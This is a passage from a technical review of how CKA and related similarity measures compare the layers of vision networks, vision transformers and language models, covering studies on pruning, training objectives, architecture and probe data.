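If the layers in a block did the same thing, one could delete most of them. In their first paper, Nguyen and colleagues reported two results that suggest this. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the image's class. The classifier's accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside a block. They then deleted residual units (the groups of layers that a skip connection bypasses) one at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the skip connections in place. Deletions from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block, but reduced it in networks without one. The drop in accuracy varied between seeds and seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was. In a 2021 summary, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that some of these layers can be removed,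 which is a weaker claim than that all of them are interchangeable.

These results don't depend on CKA, so the discovery of dominant images doesn't undermine them. But a layer can change a representation without making the classes easier to separate.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *The Tunnel Effect*. In a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on layer 7 reached 95% of the final accuracy. They called the remaining layers the tunnel. In a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers, the tunnel layers had high CKA with one another. Shorter convolutional networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full one, as long as they had at least as many layers as the part before the tunnel.

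Yet when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers of a trained network to their starting weights, accuracy fell significantly. A network can do without these layers if it is trained without them, but the output of a network trained with them depends on what they have learned. Tunnel layers also pull images of the same class closer together and discard other variation, which makes the representation worse for classifying images from a different dataset. A tunnel may not be the same as a block, because its layers keep roughly as many directions as there are classes, and Masarczyk and colleagues did not test whether a few images caused the high scores.

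Researchers have found similar blocks in language models and in models that control robots, and some use them to choose which layers to cut. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) uses high CKA only to find candidate layers, then removes them, fine-tunes the model and checks its performance. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much one layer's computation depends on what earlier layers have done. Pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to depend on each other less, which supports using similarity as a guide. However, choosing layers by similarity or by dependence often gave similar results only in the Pythia family of language models, and not in another model, Amber.

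High CKA after pruning also does not guarantee that a model stays accurate. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that models with half their layers removed kept high CKA with the deep layers of the original, even though their accuracy fell to chance.

### What the disagreement between seeds means

The blocks come from large activations that are really present in the networks, not from a computational error. These activations follow recognisable features of the images, and the blank-image test reproduces them. Two seeds whose dominant images have different backgrounds do represent those images differently. But a difference in how the networks respond to background colour is enough to produce a dark region in the late layers of a heatmap, so such a region doesn't show that they have learned different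 ways of recognising cats or trucks.

Networks trained without a dominant component, using the penalty, Shake-Shake or transfer learning, resembled their copies more closely, including in the layers where blocks would otherwise form. This is some indirect evidence that the rest of the representation is more alike across copies. However, these are not the original networks, and the changes in training may have made them more similar in other ways.

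The removal experiments avoid that problem because they don't change the weights, but they compare layers within a single network. Dropping the dominant images of both runs and recomputing CKA between the seeds would be a more direct test. If the scores rose to the level seen in smaller networks, a few images would account for the disagreement, but if they stayed low, the late layers would differ on ordinary images too.

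## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

In the best-known CKA comparison between architectures, Raghu and colleagues (2021) concluded that vision transformers are organised very differently from convolutional networks. The heatmaps do look very different, but much of the difference may come from skip connections and training, and less of it from attention, the mechanism that defines transformers.

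### How the two architectures process an image

A ResNet is a convolutional network with skip connections. Its filters cover only a few neighbouring positions at a time, so a neuron in an early layer depends on a small part of the image. The layers are grouped into stages. At the start of each new stage, the network reduces the resolution of its grid of positions and increases the number of channels, the values it computes at each position. After the last stage, it averages over all positions and classifies the image from the result. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It adds an extra class token, which it uses to classify the image after the last block. The tokens pass through a series of blocks with the same design. As in a text Transformer, each block has an attention step and a feed-forward step, with a skip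 connection around each. Attention lets every token use information from every other token from the first block onwards. The number of tokens and their width stay the same throughout.

### The heatmaps

Raghu and colleagues compared four sizes of ViT with a 50-layer ResNet and a 152-layer ResNet of twice the usual width. They trained most of the models on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million labelled images, and some only on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million. For the main heatmaps, they used samples of 10,240 JFT images that the models had not seen in training and averaged the results over 20 samples.

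The ViT heatmaps were fairly uniform, with a fine grid pattern and high CKA between early and late layers. The ResNet heatmaps were divided into stages, with much lower CKA between early and late layers.

When the researchers compared the two architectures directly, layers did not match at the same relative depth. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the ViT's layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet. With activations inside the blocks counted as layers, the lowest 60 layers of the 50-layer ResNet corresponded to about 25 layers of a small ViT, and the lowest 100 layers of the larger ResNet corresponded to the lowest 30 of the largest ViT.

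Raghu and colleagues concluded that a ViT's early layers compute their representations differently from a ResNet's, that a ViT carries information from early to late layers more strongly than a ResNet does, and that its last layers are unlike any layers in a ResNet.

### Evidence from outside CKA

The paper bases its conclusion about early layers mainly on attention distances. Each attention step has several heads, which combine information from different tokens in parallel. For each head, Raghu and colleagues measured the distance in the image to the tokens it draws on, weighted by how strongly it draws on each and averaged over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads were local and others reached across the whole image, whereas a ResNet's early layers can only be local. In the highest layers, all the heads were global.

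Access to distant parts of the image may not change what a layer represents, so the researchers also grouped the first block's heads by how far they attend. The most local heads had the highest CKA with early ResNet layers, and the score fell steadily as the heads became more global. This links the difference in early layers to attention more directly than a heatmap of whole layers can.

Raghu et al. (2021) also measured effective receptive fields, which show how strongly each part of the image influences a given position in a layer. In early layers, these fields were larger in ViTs than in ResNets. They grew gradually through the ResNets but became much more global around the middle of the ViTs. This agrees with the attention distances and helps explain why a ViT needs fewer layers to reach representations like those in the lower half of a ResNet.

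The evidence that ViTs carry information upward more strongly comes from skip connections. At each step, Raghu and colleagues divided the size of the vector that the skip connection carries by the size of what the step adds to it. The ratio was much higher in a ViT than in a ResNet, so each step of the ViT changes its input relatively little. In the first half of the ViT, the class token passed through almost unchanged while the patch tokens changed more, and in the second half this pattern reversed. The ViT's last layers therefore work mostly on the class token, which a ResNet doesn't have. This is probably why they don't resemble any of the ResNet's layers.

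The researchers then trained new ViTs, each without skip connections in one block. The heatmap split in two at that block, with very little similarity between the layers before and after it. This is good causal evidence that skip connections produce the uniform heatmap, although it still relies on CKA to measure uniformity. When the block was in the middle of the network, performance dropped by only 4%, so a ViT can evidently classify images nearly as well without a uniform heatmap.

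Experiments on training-set size suggest that data can change a ViT's internal organisation even when its architecture stays the same. The two larger ViT designs did not develop local heads in their early layers when trained only on ImageNet, and they were much less accurate than when trained on JFT. A smaller ViT did develop local heads on ImageNet. With 3% of JFT, early layers were already very similar to those of a model trained on all of it, but later layers needed far more data, especially in the larger model. Raghu and colleagues also checked the middle layers without CKA, by training linear classifiers on them with ten labelled ImageNet images per class. For the larger ViTs, these classifiers were up to 30 percentage points more accurate when the ViT had been trained on JFT rather than on ImageNet alone.

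### What else differs between the models

ViTs and ResNets differ in their skip connections as well as in their use of attention. A ResNet changes its resolution and width at every stage boundary, so its skip connections have to resize their input there. A ViT's skip connections copy their input unchanged in every block. When Raghu and colleagues removed the skip connections from a single block of a ViT, its heatmap looked like that of a network with two stages. The stages in the ResNet heatmaps may therefore reflect the resizing in the skip connections more than the use of convolution.

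Preliminary results in the same paper point in this direction. They include heatmaps for MLP-Mixer, which also cuts images into patches and has skip connections, but combines information across patches with ordinary feed-forward layers instead of attention. Its layers fell into a small early block and a large later one, and overall it behaved more like a ViT than like a ResNet. Attention can't be necessary for that resemblance, since MLP-Mixer has none. A cleaner test would compare a ViT with a convolutional network of constant width and resolution, trained the same way.

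The grid pattern is even weaker evidence of a difference, because skip connections alone produce a grid in ResNets. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, account for this by plotting the layers inside residual blocks separately from those just after a residual addition.

The way a network turns its last layer into a classification also affects CKA comparisons. Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare single tokens in the last block with patches of the input image. Away from the edges of the image, each ViT token was most similar to the patch at its own location, while positions in the ResNet were similar to patches over a wide area. This difference arose partly because a ResNet averages over positions before classifying. When they trained a ViT to average its tokens instead of using a class token, its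 tokens became much less tied to their locations.

Dominant datapoints are another possible cause of uniform heatmaps, if skip connections carry their large activations through the network. Removing a skip connection would split the heatmap in this case too. The ViT comparison came out before the discovery of dominant datapoints, and recomputing its heatmaps without the most extreme images would show whether they cause the uniformity. The small changes at each step of the ViT do suggest that the uniformity is at least partly real, since measuring them doesn't involve CKA.

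Even a real difference in representations does not necessarily mean that two networks solve the task differently. Some recurrent networks differ under CKA but compute their answers in the same way.

### Training objective against architecture

Raghu and colleagues trained all their models on labelled images, so the training objective can't explain the differences they found. But many newer vision models learn without labels, mostly using one of two kinds of objective. Joint-embedding methods, such as SimCLR, MoCo and DINO, train a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. Reconstruction methods, such as MAE and BEiT, hide part of the image and train the network to fill it in. If the objective changes a network as much as the architecture does, results from label-trained ViTs may not hold for ViTs in general.

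Within one architecture, the training objective can have a limited effect on representations. Grigg and colleagues trained 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, three with labels and three with SimCLR. The block outputs, taken after each residual addition, were similar in the two kinds of network through most of their depth and diverged quickly only in the last group of blocks. There, the label-trained networks' representations moved towards the class structure, while SimCLR's became less sensitive to the image alterations used in training. Inside the blocks, the two kinds of network were similar only in the very early layers. They seem to reach similar representations through different intermediate steps, which a heatmap of block outputs alone would not show.

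The training objective also affects how uniform a ResNet's heatmap is, so high similarity between layers is not unique to transformers. *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines* (2021) reports that average similarity between layers was 0.18 higher in ResNets trained with MoCo-v2 than in those trained with SwAV, another method that learns without labels.

Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, found larger effects in transformers. They compared three ViTs of the same design trained on ImageNet, two with joint-embedding methods (MoCo-v3 and DINO) and one with MAE. The joint-embedding models matched layer by layer, except in the last three of their twelve blocks. The MAE model was very different from both, most of all in its attention and normalization layers. The first quarter of its layers corresponded to the first half of the other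 two models' layers.

That mismatch in depth is much like the one between ViTs and ResNets, even though these three networks have the same architecture. So when half of one network corresponds to a quarter of another, the mismatch may come from the architecture, the objective or something else in the training.

Shekhar and colleagues then added convolutional networks to compare the effects of training objective and architecture. A ViT and a ResNet both trained with joint-embedding methods had consistently higher CKA than two ViTs trained with different kinds of objective. For reconstruction, they compared a ViT with ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network. Layers at similar depths scored about as high in this pair as in two ViTs with different objectives, and the ViT and ConvNeXt V2 scored clearly higher only for layers far apart in depth. The researchers concluded that the objective matters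 more than the architecture for both joint-embedding and reconstruction. The evidence is good for joint-embedding methods but weaker for reconstruction, because scores that stay high even between distant layers don't show which layers match.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) compares ViTs trained in six ways: with labels, image captions (CLIP), DINO, MoCo, MAE and BEiT. Its results only partly agree with those of Shekhar and colleagues. In the last layer, MAE's patch tokens were highly similar to those of MoCo and DINO, and its class token was as similar to theirs as to BEiT's. MoCo and DINO were also very similar to each other in the last layer, where Shekhar and colleagues found them dissimilar. Some of the conflict may arise because the two papers use different activations. *Teaching Matters* separates the class token from the patch tokens and uses only the output of the last block. How different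 MAE appears clearly depends on which activations are compared.

The same paper also qualifies the evidence from attention distances. In models trained with labels, captions or joint-embedding methods, all heads in the last layers were global, as in Raghu and colleagues' models. In models trained with MAE or BEiT, the last layers kept a mixture of local and global heads. In all six models, attention was more global in the first layers than around layers 3 to 6, also unlike the 2021 results. A ViT can evidently process local and global information in different orders, depending on its training.

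Models trained with different objectives can still learn similar representations. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) compares self-supervised methods after tuning each to the same level of performance, with three runs per method. Their representations were extremely similar under linear CKA. The methods use different formulas for much the same aim, so the important distinction may be between broad families of objective.

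### How much the choice of images matters

Raghu and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between results on ImageNet and JFT images. But both collections consist mostly of ordinary photographs, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of images.

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested the effect of probe data much more widely, with 64 vision models and 23 image collections. They took one representation per model, usually from near the output, and computed linear CKA for every pair of models on every collection. This gave 2,016 scores per collection. The correlation between two collections' scores shows whether the pairs that are most similar on one collection are also most similar on the other.

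The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The ranking of model pairs therefore mostly carries over to new images, but the scores can change considerably. Scores changed least for pairs with very high or very low average similarity and most for those in between. Medical images and aircraft photographs often gave different rankings from the other image sets. The main trends also held with an RBF kernel and with a different similarity measure.

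When the researchers grouped models by similarity, the groups followed the training objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture or size. Models trained on captioned images were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture. Self-supervised models were less similar to one another, but their similarities were the most consistent across image collections. Similarities between caption-trained and label-trained models were the least consistent. Transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly in consistency, although similarities between the two were slightly less consistent than similarities within either.

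This is the broadest evidence that the objective matters more than the architecture, but the models' objectives varied along with their training data. Only caption-trained models had learned from the very largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had used labels. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this may confound their results. Their findings don't conflict with the different heatmaps of ViTs and ResNets, because they compare only one layer per model, and two networks can have different intermediate representations and still arrange images similarly at the end.

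Models could be accurate without being similar. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA, though on datasets restricted to one kind of object, such as flowers, accurate models were nearly always similar. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more cues for telling classes apart, so different strategies can succeed.

### Newer vision encoders

The newest comparisons come from preprints, which may not have gone through peer review. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, from December 2025, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues describe the layers of a ViT as falling into a few distinct phases. This doesn't necessarily contradict the uniform heatmaps of 2021, because the study doesn't use CKA. It measures the cosine of the angle between each token's vectors at two layers, so a change of direction lowers the score even if the images keep the same arrangement. A ViT can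 also look uniform compared with a ResNet and still have phases of its own.

The preprint's main contribution is a test of whether layers in the same phase do similar work. The researchers divided DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised ViT, into two, three or four phases. They trained a substitute network, which applies a single block repeatedly within each phase, to reproduce the original activations at every layer.

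| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|
| Two repeated blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 |
| Three repeated blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 |
| Four repeated blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 |
| Original DINOv2 (base size) | 84.5% | 47.5 |

Two blocks are enough to keep 96% of the original model's classification accuracy, but they lose about a sixth of its score on segmentation, which requires labelling every pixel. In DINOv2, swapping layers within a phase preserved accuracy, but swapping them between phases destroyed it. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap that similar layers have similar functions, although the similarity matrix was computed from cosines, not CKA.

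Jacobs and colleagues also found that layers became more similar when they trained small ViTs with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. Their substitute networks could imitate untrained ViTs even better than they could imitate trained ones. The similarity between a ViT's layers therefore comes partly from its architecture and partly from how it was trained. Sharon and Dar suggest that skip connections also affect training, by making a ViT's layers change together.

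High similarity between layers also appears in medical models. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, a June 2026 preprint, reports it for the intermediate layers of four brain-scan encoders trained with different self-supervised objectives.

In *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, a single-author preprint also from June 2026, Radwan (2026) made the much bolder claim that modern vision encoders converge on the same 16-dimensional structure and that language models show a similar convergence. Radwan compared twelve vision encoders, including ResNets, ViTs and hybrids of the two, and two more trained to reconstruct masked images, using features from just before each encoder's output. On 13,394 photographs, the twelve had an average CKA of 0.865 with one another, and correcting for chance similarity barely changed this. The two reconstruction models scored only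 0.116 with each other.

Radwan attributes this contrast to training, but the score of 0.116 comes from a single pair, a ViT and a ConvNeXt V2, so it can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the architecture. The twelve models also include BEiT v2, the successor to a model trained by reconstruction, so the two groups don't divide cleanly by objective.

The high score among the twelve may be largely due to the images, which come from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. Encoders that separate these classes well will have similar Gram matrices even if they arrange the images within each class differently. MAE separates classes much less well without further training. In *Teaching Matters*, a simple classifier that looks up the most similar training images reached 45% accuracy on ImageNet with MAE's features and 76% with DINO's. Computing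 CKA within each class, as Kornblith and colleagues did, would show how much of the 0.865 is not due to class separation.

The preprint's other headline figure, 0.679, comes from comparing kinds of images, not encoders. Radwan combined the features of five encoders and found the 16 largest principal components separately for photographs, CT scans, satellite images and microscope images. The figure is the median CKA between the arrangements these sets of components produce. Sixteen random directions scored about 0.19, so there is some common structure. However, in a further check with eight kinds of images, the sets shared only about 4.5% of their directions. The results support the claim that the components arrange images similarly, but not the preprint's description of sixteen shared directions.

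Radwan also followed a ResNet during training on Imagenette. Its CKA with the combined features rose from 0.14 to 0.58 in the first 5 of 50 passes through the data and then levelled off, while accuracy kept rising from 46% to 76%. Three other combinations of architecture and objective took 10 to 25 passes to reach 90% of their final similarity. The common structure thus seems to develop before a network reaches its full accuracy, but it can take longer than the first tenth of training suggested by the preprint's summary.

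## ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and their relatives compared layer by layer

Among vision models, the training objective often affects representations more than the architecture does. Wu and colleagues compared ten language models layer by layer in 2020, and already suspected that the objective matters a great deal in them too. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so the study is now mostly of historical interest, but it is an early source of the claim that related language models match layer by layer. It also applies CKA and several other measures to the same models, which helps show which results depend on the measure.

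### What the models learn to predict

A contextual word representation is the vector that a model computes for a word in a particular sentence. "Bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank", whereas older methods gave a word the same vector in every sentence. Each layer computes a new vector, so a 12-layer model produces 12 representations of each word.

The models learn by predicting words from their context, but differ in which context they can use. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the two main objectives. In causal language modelling, the model predicts each word from the words to its left. In masked language modelling, the model predicts hidden words from the words on both sides.

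| Family | Versions compared | Building block | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Original (2 hidden layers), larger 4-layer version, Transformer version | Recurrent network, except in the Transformer version | The next word reading forwards and the previous word reading backwards |
| GPT | GPT, GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | Transformer | The next word |
| BERT | Base (12 layers), large (24 layers) | Transformer | Masked words |
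| XLNet | Base (12 layers), large (24 layers) | Transformer | Words in a shuffled order, so that the context can lie on either side |

The training objective also affects what each layer has to represent. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) estimated how much information the representation at each position retains about the word there. In a model trained to predict the next word, this information decreased through the layers, while information about the next word increased. In a model trained on masked words, information about the word at each position decreased at first, then recovered in the top two layers. One would therefore expect the top layers of GPT-2 and BERT to differ, since GPT-2 predicts the next word, while BERT predicts masked words at their own positions.

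### The measures

Wu and colleagues ran the models on the development set of the Penn Treebank and recorded every word's activations at every layer. Their simplest measure compares single neurons. For each neuron xₖ in one layer, it finds the neuron yⱼ in the other layer with the strongest correlation ρ, positive or negative, and then averages over the N neurons of the first layer:

neuron similarity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |ρ(xₖ, yⱼ)|

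A second measure uses linear regression to predict each neuron in one layer from all the neurons in the other. The researchers compared whole layers using linear CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA. They also compared attention weights, which measure how strongly each attention head draws on each word. For these, they found the best match for each head and also applied CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA to all the heads of a layer together.

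The neuron measure and CKA can give very different scores for the same two layers. Rotating the four-input square from the worked example by 45 degrees leaves its CKA with the original at 1, but each neuron's best correlation is only 0.71. The gap can be much larger in wide layers. If a layer has 768 neurons, as in BERT-base, and they are uncorrelated with equal variance, a rotation can spread each neuron evenly over all 768. This leaves CKA at 1 but lowers the neuron similarity to 1/√768, or about 0.04.

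### Families and relative depth

Models in the same family were more alike than models in different families. Under CKA, BERT-base resembled BERT-large, and the original ELMo resembled the 4-layer version. Wu and colleagues present these results as heatmaps without a table of scores, so readers can rank the similarities more easily than they can measure them.

The heatmap for the two BERT models has a bright diagonal, so layers at the same relative depth are the most similar. Wu and colleagues did not count how often the best match was at the expected depth. The match in depth is probably only approximate, since matching layers by CKA gave the wrong layer about a quarter of the time even in Rahamim and Belinkov's test on BERT models that differ only in their seed.

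Between model families, relative depth is a less reliable guide to which layers match. XLNet's lower layers were more similar to BERT's higher layers than to BERT's lower ones. Wu and colleagues suspected that XLNet's shuffled prediction order caused this. In parallel work, they found that BERT mostly needed features from its higher layers to do well on language tasks, while XLNet's lower and middle layers were enough. This supports the idea that the two models have similar features at different depths, because task performance is measured without CKA.

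### Lower layers

Across models, lower layers were more similar than higher ones. Wu and colleagues inferred this from horizontal stripes in the heatmaps, which appeared under all the whole-layer measures and most clearly under CKA. The stripes are not evidence that the lower layers correspond one to one, as a bright diagonal would be.

The researchers attributed this to the shared input, as in image networks, and their comparison with untrained models supports that explanation. Most layers of the trained models had little in common with the untrained ones, but the bottom layers resembled many untrained layers, perhaps because an untrained network simply passes its input upwards.

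Untrained GPT-2 and XLNet models were also more similar within each family than across the two. Training data can't explain this, since these models had not been trained on any. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits words into pieces, because Wu and colleagues used only the last piece of each word. If two models split words in the same way, the last piece of each word will be the same in both, even before training.

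### Similar layers with different neurons

The measures differed most clearly on models from different families, which showed considerable similarity under CKA but very little under the neuron measure. Different layers within a single model, however, had many similar neurons.

Regression gave higher similarity between models than any other measure. So a neuron in one model may have no single counterpart in another, even though a weighted sum of the other model's neurons reproduces it well. The two models can contain much of the same information but divide it differently among their neurons.

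Skip connections probably explain much of the difference between comparisons within a model and comparisons across models. In a Transformer, they add each neuron's value to the neuron at the same position in the next layer, so neurons in neighbouring layers tend to correlate, whereas separate models have no such connections between them.

Changing the seed also changes most individual neurons, so different neurons don't necessarily indicate different architectures. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens of text in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, but findings about most of the others may not apply to the same model trained from another seed.

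Speech models show the same contrast. *Speech Representation Analysis based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities* (El Kheir, Ali and Chowdhury, 2024) compared wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which both learn from unlabelled recordings. The models converged on similar representations overall but not on similar individual neurons.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how localized a layer's information is, meaning how much of it is in single neurons, by subtracting the layer's average SVCCA similarity to all other layers from its average neuron similarity. This score mostly rose with depth, and they concluded that higher layers are more localized. But the score also rises when SVCCA similarity falls and neuron similarity stays the same. Since higher layers are less similar across models, that could account for part of the increase.

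### Where the measures agree

The finding that models from the same family resemble each other has the broadest support, because it holds for single neurons, whole layers and attention weights. It also held when Wu and colleagues replaced the Penn Treebank with text from the web.

The evidence that layers match by relative depth is narrower. Besides the CKA result for BERT, the attention weights of the GPT-2 models matched at the same relative depth under SVCCA and, less clearly, under PWCCA. The pattern was fainter in XLNet and BERT. Attention weights were not generally similar between lower layers, but those in all layers of the GPT-2 models resembled those in the bottom layers of BERT-large.

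The similarity between families appears under all three whole-layer measures, but these measures are not fully independent. SVCCA and PWCCA, as Wu and colleagues computed it, discard the directions with the least variance, and CKA gives those directions little weight. If a few directions held nearly all the variance, the three measures would compare mostly the same directions. Their agreement makes an error specific to the CKA formula less likely, but it does not show that the models are similar in their low-variance directions.

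Individual attention heads often had a close match in other models, but the full sets of heads were less alike, which is the reverse of the pattern for neurons.

### What released models cannot separate

Agreement between measures can't show why models in a family are alike. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models in a family share training data, which differs between families. Families also differ in objective, tokenizer and often architecture. Later models have the same problem. *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (2022) notes that RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ELECTRA differ from BERT in tokenization, training procedure and amount of training text.

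Size is the easiest factor to assess, since BERT-base and BERT-large differ mainly in size and still resemble each other. The Transformer version of ELMo gives some indication of the objective's effect. It has the same objective as the other ELMo models but a different architecture, and it resembled both them and GPT more than it resembled BERT or XLNet. Shared data could explain its similarity to the other ELMo models, but its similarity to GPT is harder to explain this way. Transformer ELMo and GPT both predict neighbouring words in reading order, which suggests that the objective matters.

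Voita and colleagues had tested this directly a year earlier. They trained Transformers with the same data, architecture and starting weights to predict the next word, predict masked words or translate. They used PWCCA to compare the models layer by layer on 5,000 sentences. Changing the objective made a much larger difference than changing the starting weights. The translation and masked-word models were closer to each other than to the next-word model, possibly because both see the whole sentence. The findings held for two language pairs and for training sets of 2.5 million to 38 million sentences.

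Because the next-word and masked-word objectives also differ in direction, this experiment doesn't separate the two factors. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, could do so to some extent with speech models. They trained nine models on the same 960 hours of recordings, varying the objective, the direction and the building block. Linear CKA and SVCCA gave the same pattern on two sets of probe recordings:

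- Models with the same objective were always more similar than models with different objectives, even when the latter had the same direction and building block.
- Among models with the same objective, direction mattered more than building block. A recurrent network that read only forwards was more like a forward-reading Transformer than like a recurrent network that read both ways.
- Reading both ways also made models trained to predict upcoming sound more similar to those trained on masked sound.

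These controlled experiments are better evidence of the objective's effect than the comparison of released models, although one uses PWCCA and the other uses speech.

### Later encoders

Later studies of encoders, the BERT-like models that read text in both directions, support some of the 2020 findings. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* found that agreement across BERT seeds drops with depth, and this drop doesn't depend on CKA. The paper aligned the models with a trained invertible network and measured a distance of about 0.02 in the first six layers, rising to more than 0.06 in the last six.

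But lower layers can also differ when the objective changes. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, continued training a 22-layer encoder on French medical text. One version predicted masked words throughout, while another predicted the next word for most of the training before returning to masked words. In the lowest eight layers, the two versions differed (measured as 1 − CKA) 5 to 44 times as much as two seeds of the masked-word version did. In the middle and upper layers, the ratio was close to 1. The changes in the lower layers also mattered for performance, since freezing those layers during next-word training lowered the average score on eight medical tasks from 61.6% to 59.3%, close to the 58.9% of the version trained only on masked words.

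Overall CKA was about 0.44 between the two objectives and 0.50 between the two seeds, so most of the difference was present even when the objective stayed the same. Wu and colleagues had only one training run of each model, so some of the differences they found between the upper layers of different families may be no larger than those between two runs of the same model.

Comparisons with newer models also depend on the measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports middle-layer CKA of 0.16–0.42 among three next-word models, but at most 0.11 between them and the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. A measure based on how many nearest neighbours two models share did not clearly separate these two kinds of pairs.

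## Large language models of different families and sizes

Published CKA scores don't show whether the layers of newer language models match each other more closely than those of BERT and GPT-2 do. A closer match is plausible because most language models released since 2023 are Transformers that predict the next word and are trained on overlapping collections of web text. However, average CKA for pairs of next-word models is 0.05 in one study and above 0.9 in another. The studies use different prompts, tokens and layers, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

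### Two sizes of one model

In the preprint *Beyond Neural Incompatibility*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using Python programming tasks from HumanEval as probe data. The smaller model has 32 layers of 4,096 neurons and the larger one has 40 layers of 5,120. Similarity was highest near the diagonal of the heatmap, so layers at about the same relative depth matched best, as in BERT-base and BERT-large.

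Gu and colleagues then trained the smaller model's layers to imitate selected layers of the larger one, and the heatmap looked much the same afterwards. The two models therefore matched before this training. But a heatmap doesn't show how often the best match is at exactly the expected depth. Two sizes of Llama 2 are also an easy case, because they share a tokenizer and a developer.

### Models from different families

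Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared 23 open models from eight families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took the activations of each prompt's last token at every layer. For each pair of models, they computed linear CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, then averaged all the values into one score. They repeated this on four sets of prompts: 1,000 Wikipedia passages (WikiText), 1,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

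Of the paper's 276 pairs of models, 253 are pairs of different models, and the rest pair each of the 23 models with itself. The highest WikiText score, 0.92, is for Phi-4 compared with itself. The score is an average over a grid of layer pairs. It is below 1 because most of those pairs are of different layers, and it is high because nearly all of Phi-4's layers resemble one another. Two models with several distinct stages could match perfectly, layer for layer, and still get a much lower average.

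Models from the same family tended to be more similar, and Google's Gemma models were generally less similar to the rest. Yet the lowest WikiText score, 0.106, was between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Averaging over mismatched layers can't fully explain this, because the pair still had the lowest score, 0.288, when Potter and colleagues used only each layer's best match in the other model. Two sizes of a model from the same family therefore don't always match the way the Llama 2 models did.

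Radwan, whose preprint also covers vision encoders, found much higher similarity among six language models trained to predict the next word: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Qwen3. Radwan ran 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, through the models, averaged the activations over all tokens in each sentence, and used only the middle layer of each model.

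The preprint uses PCKA, a variant that computes linear CKA from only the largest principal components of a representation, here 200. Radwan then calibrated the scores by rescaling them against scores from shuffled inputs. Neither step should change the results much, because linear CKA already gives small components little weight and chance similarity is low with 5,000 inputs.

The median calibrated score for the 15 pairs was 0.907, and the lowest was 0.834. On 5,000 WikiText sentences, the median was 0.907 at a quarter of the models' depth and 0.886 at three quarters. Four BERT-type models had a median of 0.815 with one another but 0.390 with the next-word models. This gap fits the earlier evidence that the training objective matters, although BERT-type models usually also differ from recent next-word models in size and training data.

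Radwan's scores show no sign of a family effect. The two Qwen3 models, the only pair from one family, scored 0.927 with each other, while the smaller of them scored 0.978 with Llama 3 and 0.965 with Mistral. Gemma 2 was not an outlier either, since its median score with the other five models was 0.894, slightly above the larger Qwen3's 0.877. A single pair is little evidence against a family effect. The models clearly rank differently in the two studies, although Potter and colleagues' lowest scores came from a later generation of Gemma.

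### What the score of 0.907 reflects

Radwan reports that a single dominant direction accounts for the structure the language models share. If that direction held nearly all the variance, a score of 0.907 would mean a correlation of about 0.95 between the sentences' positions along it, and would provide almost no evidence about the other directions.

Sentence length could produce such a direction. In many language models, the first token of any text has far larger activations than later tokens. Suppose the first token's activation along some direction is 1,000 and every other token's is near zero. The average is then about 200 over a 5-token sentence and about 50 over a 20-token sentence. Two models with this property would both arrange sentences by length, so their CKA would be high even if they represented the sentences' meanings quite differently.

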